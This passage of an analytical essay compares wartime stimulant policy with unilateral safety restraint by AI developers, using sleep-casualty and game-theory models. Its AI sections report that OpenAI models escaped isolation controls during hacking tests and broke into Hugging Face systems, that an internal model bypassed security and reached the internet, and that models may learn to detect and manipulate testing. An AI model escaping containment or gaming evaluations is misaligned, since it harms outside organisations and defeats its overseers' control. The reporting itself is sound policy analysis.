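where *A* and *B* are the sizes of the two forces and *k* is the effectiveness of each soldier. The formula gives little support to the idea that a slight edge decides wars. If A's soldiers become 5% more effective, A's casualties fall by about 5%, and A could get the same result with 2.5% more troops. The Olympics are different because the competitors are so closely matched that a tiny improvement can turn a loser into a champion. Williams applied the same reasoning to special forces, who rarely fight their equals in a symmetrical contest.

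Sleep matters more because it affects both terms. Soldiers who sleep for a fraction τ of the day are missing from the force for that time, which leaves 1 − τ of it. But they fight better for having slept. Williams represented this with tanh(τ/τ₀), a curve that rises quickly and then levels off, where τ₀ is the amount of sleep below which performance drops sharply. Casualties are then proportional to

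1 / [(1 − τ)² × tanh(τ/τ₀)].

The best amount of sleep is the one that minimizes this. The table shows what the formula gives for three levels of need. The last is a giraffe's, which Williams used as an extreme case.

| Sleep need (τ₀) | Best amount of sleep | Casualties, compared with an 8-hour need |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | 6.2 hours | 100% |
| 6 hours | 5.5 hours | 83% |
| 1.9 hours | 2.9 hours | 51% |

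Williams gives the reduction for a 6-hour sleep need as 23%, while the published formula yields about 17%, but both figures are large. If only the enemy cut its sleep need from 8 hours to 6, the other side's casualties would rise by about 20%. If both sides did, the changes would cancel out, as *b* does in the drug game.

The model is only a rough guide, because Williams chose the tanh curve as a rule of thumb and didn't fit it to combat records. It also seems to understate the harm from short nights. In the model, when soldiers who need 8 hours of sleep get 4 instead of the ideal 6.2, casualties rise by only 11%. In a laboratory study that Williams cites, lapses of attention rose 16-fold among people restricted to 4 hours in bed for two weeks, compared with three- to fourfold among those allowed 8 hours.

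The group concluded that an enemy with a significant sleep advantage would pose a "serious threat", but that the technical likelihood of such an advantage was "small at present". It acknowledged that little was known about what adversaries were doing, but thought they would at least consider such methods. This was an assumption about motive, not a finding about any programme.

The study advised the US military to watch foreign sleep research, keep strong research teams of its own, and train analysts to tell a statistically significant result from a useful one. It also recommended that military scientists test drugs, including ampakines, for safety and effectiveness, to provide a baseline for judging what an enemy might achieve. It did not recommend issuing them. Fear of rivals prompted the study, but it recommended gathering better information, which costs little and puts no soldier at risk.

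The press made the study sound more exciting. A July 2008 column in Slate took it as a sign that an enhancement arms race was under way, quoted the casualty estimates, and called saving lives the "trump card for any controversial biotechnology". This reading is easy to understand, because the estimate of what a breakthrough would be worth is vivid, while the judgement that one is unlikely takes up a single dry sentence.

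### Claims about China

American officials have talked openly about enhanced Chinese soldiers since 2020, which makes it more important to distinguish what a rival could gain from what it is known to have. In December 2020 John Ratcliffe, then the US Director of National Intelligence, wrote in the *Wall Street Journal* that China had conducted "human testing" on members of its armed forces in the hope of developing soldiers with biologically enhanced capabilities. He attributed this to US intelligence but published none of the evidence. The claim may be true, but "human testing" could cover anything from gene editing to a modafinil trial like the ones Western air forces run.

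A year later the US Commerce Department restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and its research institutes, citing their support for the Chinese military and "purported brain-control weaponry". The restriction is documented, but the department asserted little about the weapons by calling them "purported". The restriction shows that a government worried about a rival's research can try to slow the rival down instead of loosening the rules for its own soldiers.

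In April 2025 the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which Congress had created, warned that China was moving towards dominance in the field and urged the US government to spend at least $15 billion over five years. It raised the prospect of genetically enhanced Chinese soldiers in future warfare but did not claim that such troops already exist. The proposed spending would cover biotechnology in general, including manufacturing and medicine.

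The fullest recent argument for speeding up is *All Too Quiet on the Western Neuroenhancement Front*, an article on the website War on the Rocks by Łukasz Kamieński (2026), a historian of military drugs. He urges the United States and its allies to fast-track brain stimulation because China is combining biotechnology with AI. He cites brain-computer interface research at China's National University of Defense Technology, the China Brain Project (begun in 2016), and a parallel military project.

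| Subject | Public evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Tests on Chinese soldiers | An American official's statement citing intelligence | That the tests were dangerous, or that they worked |
| Brain-computer interfaces | University research and a national programme with military uses | That China will field them and gain a decisive lead |
| Genetically enhanced troops | Heavy Chinese investment in biotechnology | That China will use it to alter soldiers |

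Kamieński concedes that the Chinese programmes have "likely not reached deployment" and says that the United States leads the field. He argues that uncertainty about the Chinese programmes is still a reason for sustained Western research, because waiting for proof could mean acting too late. That is a fair argument for monitoring and modest experiments, but not for urgency, because some uncertainty about a secretive rival will always remain, and the same reasoning would justify a crash programme in almost anything.

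Other writers make similar claims with similar gaps. In *Cognitive Warfare*, the private intelligence firm Grey Dynamics expects China to have advanced capabilities within the decade, but it found no public information that China is fielding working brain-computer interfaces now. Giordano and Schmidle (2026), in *Cognitive Warfare and the Brain-as-Battlespace*, published by the US National Defense University, call the area "neurostrategic competition". The label may be useful for planning, but it assumes that a race exists, which would have to be shown with evidence.

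Much of this also has little to do with wakefulness. A brain-computer interface that helps a soldier control drones is a different technology from a tablet that keeps a pilot awake, and a Chinese lead in one would not be evidence of a lead in the other.

### The British and German paper

The paper Human Augmentation, which British and German defence planners published in 2021, comes closer than most official documents to saying that rivalry could change what is ethical. The planners expected potential adversaries to have fewer ethical and legal scruples. They thought national interest would influence the moral calculation about augmentation and might fundamentally reshape it. They also suggested that a state could have a duty to augment its people when that would protect them from new threats.

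Someone who wanted to weaken consent rules could quote this. But the planners also wanted their countries to gain an advantage without giving up the values they were defending, and they urged governments to work through the ethics early rather than wait for others to do it. The paper was a forecast and a contribution to debate, and it did not change official policy or any soldier's right to refuse a drug.

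### Rhetoric and conduct

Kamieński advocates faster research, but he also asks for informed consent, the right to opt out without damage to a career, and ethicists with real authority over projects. If fear of China were overriding caution, one would expect advocates like him to attack these safeguards. He does want the ethicists to help research along and not become a "procedural bottleneck", which hints that they might come under pressure. He would start with training, recovery from trauma and jobs such as image analysis, and leave direct use in combat until later.

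He also acknowledges weaknesses in the science. Two meta-analyses conflict on whether electrical stimulation improves working memory. Stimulation made novice jazz musicians more creative but seemed to hinder experienced ones, which is a problem for a technology that people often imagine using on elite troops. In one study of active-duty soldiers, it improved attention and reactions but increased risk-taking.

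The American military has had many chances to rush brain-stimulation equipment into service. Engineers on a DARPA project had built a prototype helmet with ultrasound stimulation by 2010, and Navy units, including SEAL Team Six, tried a company's brain-stimulating headphones in 2016. Kamieński complains that none of these promising designs has moved into development. CX717 got no further, and the drugs that American aircrew can obtain, dextroamphetamine and modafinil, both began as civilian medicines.

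Weak results explain much of this record, and a force needs no restraint to reject a drug that doesn't work. A harder test of restraint would come if a trial found something that cut the need for sleep by a quarter but carried a serious long-term risk, and the Pentagon believed that China had it too.

Secrecy is the other reason for caution. DARPA released its RESTORE slides to the public and allowed foreign organisations to lead bids, which an agency hiding a decisive lead would be unlikely to do. But a classified programme would leave no such public record, and in MKULTRA American officials secretly abandoned consent because they feared a rival. The open record since 2001 contains a good deal of competitive language but no case in which officials relaxed a limit on human trials because of it.

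## What the record suggests about holding back on AI alone

The history of military stimulants can seem to support either side of the argument about whether an AI developer can hold back alone. Germany, Japan, Britain and the United States all issued amphetamines within a few years of one another, which may suggest that rivals race and restraint fails. But the RAF kept its ban for more than two years after learning of Pervitin, and the US Air Force gave up go pills in 1991 without asking for anything in return, which could be read as evidence that an AI developer can hold back too.

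The record supports neither conclusion. Most forces issued stimulants because their people were tired, and would probably have done so even if the enemy had none. The forces that held back gave up little, and the harm they avoided would have been to their own crews. An AI developer that holds back alone may give up much more, and many of the people it protects will be outside the organization.

### Harm to the other side

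In the drug game, each side weighs a benefit *a* that it would get even without a rival, an advantage *b* over its rival, and a harm *h* to its own people. Extending the game to AI requires a fourth quantity, the harm *r* that each side's use of AI does to the other.

| This side's choice | Other side abstains | Other side acts |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 0 | −*b* − *r* |
| Act | *a* + *b* − *h* | *a* − *h* − *r* |

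Each side suffers *r* if the other acts, regardless of its own choice, so *r* doesn't affect that choice. Each side still acts whenever *a* + *b* > *h*. But both would now be better off if both abstained whenever *a* < *h* + *r*, which is easy to satisfy if *r* is large.

If *a* = 2, *b* = 3, *h* = 1 and *r* = 0, both sides act and each gains 1, so a ban would hurt them both. If *r* = 4 instead, both sides still act for the same reasons, but each loses 3.

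With *r* = 4, a side that holds back alone ends up at −7 instead of −3, while its rival rises from −3 to 4. Their combined payoff rises by 3, even though the abstainer loses 4. If a law charged each side for the harm it did to the other, any charge above 4 would make abstaining the better choice, even against a rival that paid nothing. A developer that cared about outsiders as much as about itself would act as if it already faced a charge equal to *r*.

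A severe AI accident might hurt everyone, including the developer that caused it. Suppose each side's use adds an expected harm *q* to both sides, on top of the ordinary harm of 1 to its own people. Then *h* = 1 + *q* and *r* = *q*. If *q* is below 0.5, both sides gain from acting. If *q* is between 0.5 and 4, each side acts and both lose. If *q* is above 4, each side abstains even if the other doesn't.

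A developer that thinks the danger is great enough therefore has a selfish reason to hold back alone, but only if doing so reduces the danger. If the catastrophe is just as likely once a rival goes ahead, as in the RAND model, the developer no longer has that reason. Much of the disagreement about unilateral restraint is over whether one developer's restraint reduces the danger.

Stimulants have an *r* close to zero. Germany bore the harm from its soldiers' addiction, and the epidemic in Japan after the war hurt Japanese civilians. If amphetamine contributed to the Tarnak Farm bombing, it harmed people outside the American forces, but they were allies.

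AI has already clearly harmed an organisation other than its developer. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards reduced. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target it, according to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*. Developers fear much worse from later models, including biological weapons and the loss of human control. But most uses of AI, such as drafting an email, have an *r* near zero, and the comparison with stimulants holds up well for them.

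### Where AI differs from a go pill

A stimulant improves reaction speed in the early morning by a few percentage points more than caffeine does. AI developers believe they are competing for a much larger advantage. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the voluntary safety rules of the company that makes Claude, lists energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as fields in which automated research could upset the global balance of power. If that is right, *b* is very large for AI.

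But *a* is large too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hopes for better medicine, faster science and less poverty, none of which depends on beating anyone. Some of the hurry in AI would therefore remain even without rivals, just as tired aircrew had reason to want go pills whether or not the enemy took them.

Harm from AI may also take longer to notice. A ground test reveals a pilot's bad reaction to a stimulant within a day or so, and some AI failures appear almost as quickly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks, which exposed new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access and used the failures to design new tests, so the limited use worked much as a ground test should. But Anthropic warns that models may become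 increasingly able to detect and manipulate testing, which a stimulant can't do, even though a pilot who badly wants to fly can hide a headache.

Stimulant use is easy to reverse. General McPeak ended it with one message, and any drug left in his pilots' blood was gone within days. A company can withdraw an AI model about as easily if the model runs only on the company's own computers, but not after its weights (the numbers that make the model work) have been published or stolen.

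Checking whether rivals are holding back is harder with AI than with drugs in some ways and easier in others. In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" (reported in Quartz, 2026). But companies sell their models, so competitors soon learn what a released model can do. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies with access like an employee's, and Anthropic has begun working with some. No air force in the Second World War would have let neutral doctors inspect its squadrons. AI restraint may therefore be easier to verify between companies in one country than drug restraint was between enemies, though it is probably much harder to verify between the United States and China.

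Unlike a lead in wakefulness, a lead in AI may grow, because AI helps to build the next AI. Staying awake tonight doesn't help a crew stay awake next month, and tolerance weakens the tablets' effect. In November 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. According to the filing, quoted in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on observations of current ones.

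If AI progress doubles in pace, a six-week delay sets a lab back by as much progress as a twelve-week delay would have before. Even so, a lab that follows the same path six weeks later stays six weeks behind. The delay becomes decisive only if the leader can use its lead to shut others out, or if the delayed lab runs short of money or staff.

Restraint is more valuable for AI than it was for stimulants because AI poses more danger to outsiders. But whoever holds back first also gives up more, since AI offers a larger advantage and a rival's lead could grow. Given such large differences, the behavior of AI developers is better evidence about AI restraint than the behavior of the RAF.

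### What AI developers have held back

OpenAI paused some of its work at least three times in the summer and autumn of 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the largest of the early measures, a two-week halt to reinforcement learning on the latest models the company meant to release. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from scores on its own attempts. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* covers a later pause, from 20 September to 1 October. On 30 November, Anthropic announced its delay to pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model.

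| 2026 | Developer | What it held back | Duration | Known cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Internal access to a model for long tasks | Not published | Not published |
| August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, with its largest planned run still on hold afterwards | "Great cost and delays" to research |
| September | OpenAI | Training and testing of its most capable models | 11 days | Not published |
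| November | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next generation of models | At least six weeks | About six weeks of progress |
| November | Anthropic | General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse filters improve | Some launches slipped |

OpenAI acted on its own experience. The August measures followed the Hugging Face break-in and early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might be able to carry out very dangerous cyberattacks. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the September pause came after an internal model bypassed security controls and reached the internet without permission. The RAF also based its policy on its own tests and observations, although OpenAI had to learn from real incidents.

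The pauses delayed work without cancelling it. On 1 September, two weeks after announcing the August measures, OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks, its first model at that level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* set out stronger safeguards for releasing it. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing or staging some releases but neither was stopping.

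Some of the burden continues after a pause ends. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring requires about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors, which is a daily constraint for a company short of computing power. During the September pause, OpenAI also proposed a stricter norm in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*: developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it.

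Anthropic's six-week delay looks more precautionary, because Amodei said no incident had prompted it. The company is also moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, including several of its most senior capabilities leaders. After it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to improve later ones. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports these measures and quotes Amodei's view that six weeks is "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay would use up half of a three-month lead.

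Investors seem to have been less worried. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose on the news. That counts against the assumption that investors always punish a company for slowing down, though one day's trading is weak evidence, and they could have been pleased about something else in the announcement.

No agreement required any of these measures. The longest pause with a fixed length was Anthropic's six weeks, whereas the RAF kept its ban for three years. These measures are good evidence that a leading developer will accept a short delay, but almost no evidence about whether it would accept a long one.

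### Rules that depend on competitors

In its original 2023 policy, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. It dropped that commitment in February 2026. Semafor reported that an executive explained the change by saying unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

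Anthropic gives the same reason at greater length in its current policy. It attributes the change to a "collective action problem", because the overall risk depends on what every developer does. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" the recommendations "unilaterally".

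This meets the test for a race overriding safety more clearly than any decision about stimulants. By its own account, Anthropic loosened a safety norm because it feared what its rivals would do, and no air force left as plain a statement of its motive.

Some caution is still in order. Anthropic was acting on a forecast, since it wrote that the situation it feared, in which one careful developer pauses while others rush ahead, had not yet arisen. A company with a lot of revenue at stake may also find the competitive argument convenient. And the new policy added duties, such as detailed public risk reports, with outside review in some cases.

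Nine months later, Anthropic delayed its next model, although the policy did not clearly require it to. In April it had clarified that it remained free to pause even when the rules did not require it. Anthropic thus acted more cautiously even after weakening its written commitment. The RAF's rules, by contrast, were more cautious than its conduct, since they required ground tests that its doctors had no time to carry out. A voluntary delay protects people as well as a promised one while it lasts, but rivals can't rely on it when they make their own plans.

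Anthropic's present commitments depend on what competitors do:

- If it has, or will soon have, a model that crosses its threshold for automated research, and clear evidence that nobody else soon will, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends when it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case, it will match or exceed their overall level of protection, and delay until it does.
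- If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily by delaying.

The commitment that applies to a leader follows the logic of *Racing to the Precipice*, in which a leader can be only as safe as its lead allows. If American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, this commitment will seldom apply. The commitment to match careful competitors could support mutual restraint, but it requires strong evidence about all of them, so one secretive lab could keep it from taking effect.

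OpenAI has had a similar clause since April 2025. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and to keep its safeguards at a more protective level. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, including from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks.

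OpenAI could loosen its rules and still keep its promise about overall risk, because once a rival sells a model that helps attackers, a second model with the same capabilities may add little danger. That reasoning is sound if attackers need only one such model, but it fails if each developer's model can cause its own accident, since a second careless lab then adds to the risk.

OpenAI didn't mention the clause in its published account of the August measures, and it was tightening its safeguards at the time. In May 2026, the company still called the framework containing the clause its foundation for managing severe risks (OpenAI, 2026), but in August it announced that it was rewriting it. The new version will be a better guide to whether the company still wants this freedom.

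Semafor reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and of Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, had both suggested that no single company could slow down without help from regulators. But OpenAI's two pauses in August and September and Anthropic's delay suggest that a company can slow down alone, at least for some weeks.

### The argument over moving first

Anthropic's main argument against a long pause by one developer is that the least careful companies would then set the pace, while careful ones would lose the ability to do safety research. This could be true if a careful lab's research and example remove more danger than the lab adds by speeding up the field. Amodei acknowledges this trade-off and says that Anthropic's record supports its strategy. But Anthropic has a strong interest in that conclusion because its business is building AI, and nobody can observe how the industry would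 have developed without the company.

In June 2026 Anthropic also argued that a pause by one lab would change who leads without producing the wider deliberation needed. A credible slowdown would require several well-funded labs, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. Otherwise, a lab that quietly continued could take the lead.

That is a good argument against an open-ended pause, but it is weaker against a short delay, because a lab that is three months ahead can stop for six weeks and still be ahead. Slowing down alone may also have a partial benefit, since rivals in Gan's theoretical model slow down somewhat when one lab does.

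Amodei also calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. This argument limits how long democracies can wait, but it gives a company no reason to skip a precaution that takes less time than its country's lead. Its strength also depends on how close the authoritarian rival is, and official claims about Chinese super-soldiers show that people can speak confidently about a rival's programme with little public evidence.

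The best argument for going first is that others may follow. Amodei calls this a "race to the top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If restraint attracts staff and customers, that benefit offsets part of the lost *b*.

Amodei's account is an interested party's recollection, but there is firmer evidence that safety practices spread. Eleven other companies adopted frameworks like Anthropic's after it published the first one, according to GovAI, and laws in California, New York and the European Union drew on those frameworks. The Allies likewise copied one another's rules on Benzedrine. Copying a written policy is easier than matching another company's pause, though, and Anthropic itself later dropped the most demanding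 promise in its framework.

Pauses haven't spread as readily. When OpenAI stopped some training in August, Anthropic replied that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Anthropic's own delay came three months later, and it isn't clear whether OpenAI's example influenced it. The day before Anthropic announced that delay, Google DeepMind credited AI self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

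Many people in the industry would prefer a common rule. In July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). Critics accused the signatories of seeking rules that would favour their own companies and of being naive about China. They also pointed out that the labs could simply stop. *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (The AI Daily Brief, 2026) says this last objection has merit.

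According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI's answer is that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, not private companies acting alone. That is a fair point about who should have the final say, but it isn't a reason for a company to wait for a law before taking a precaution it already thinks wise. OpenAI's own pauses show that a company doesn't have to wait.

People also dispute whether "race" is the right word. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) makes the standard comparison to a prisoner's dilemma. In a one-off version of that game, a lab would do best to press on even if it knew that every rival had stopped. But Anthropic promises to match careful competitors, and the employees ask in their statement for the means to slow down together. People who expected to cheat would have little reason to want either. Their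 position is closer to a coordination game, in which each lab would prefer to slow down if the others did.

Promises of this kind are easy to make, so they don't prove what a lab would do. But the label matters, because a company that believes its rivals will inevitably cheat has no reason to seek assurance that they won't, and may help to create the race it fears. Historians who describe a wartime "psychoactive arms race" similarly make rivalry look more important than it appears in the RAF's files. The word "race" has more support in AI, since at least one leading developer has written that competition changed its safety policy.

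A call for coordination may also go unanswered. A governance centre at Fudan University in Shanghai analysed Anthropic's proposal for a global pause and judged that the public and industry response fell short of the company's hopes.

### Lessons that survive the differences

Similar behaviour by rivals is poor evidence of a race, in AI as in the war. Two labs may release similar models in the same month because customers want them, and each would have done so without the other. As with stimulants, the useful evidence is a dated record of what a developer knew, which rule it changed and why. Anthropic's policy is valuable because it provides such a record, even for readers who dislike the decision.

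Safety rules also need enough staff and equipment, which the RAF's ground tests seem to have lacked. OpenAI now expects its staff to stop suspicious activity if they can't rule out a serious security violation within 30 minutes. Whether they can do that will depend on how many alarms they receive and how many people are on duty, so those numbers matter as well as the wording when judging a developer's promise.

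A safer substitute makes restraint easier, as caffeine and modafinil did, but only if it meets most of the need. It is hard to think of a substitute for general intelligence, which developers want for nearly everything.

The RAF's restraint is most encouraging for cases where an AI developer would itself suffer the harm, since an organisation has reason to avoid such harm whatever its rivals do. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident partly fits this pattern, because the company's models had also compromised some of its own research systems.

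The record is much less encouraging when outsiders would bear the harm. No force in the stimulant record gave up a large advantage to spare its enemy's people, and a developer facing a high *r* would have to do something similar. A law could change the developer's incentives by making it pay for harm to others, or by binding its competitors too. Amodei's proposals would bind competitors. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that they include blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. With *a* = 2, *b* = 3, *h* = 1 and *r* = 4, a ban that bound both sides would leave each of them 3 better off. An American law would bind only companies within its reach, so restraint between the United States and China would still need a way for each to check on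 the other.
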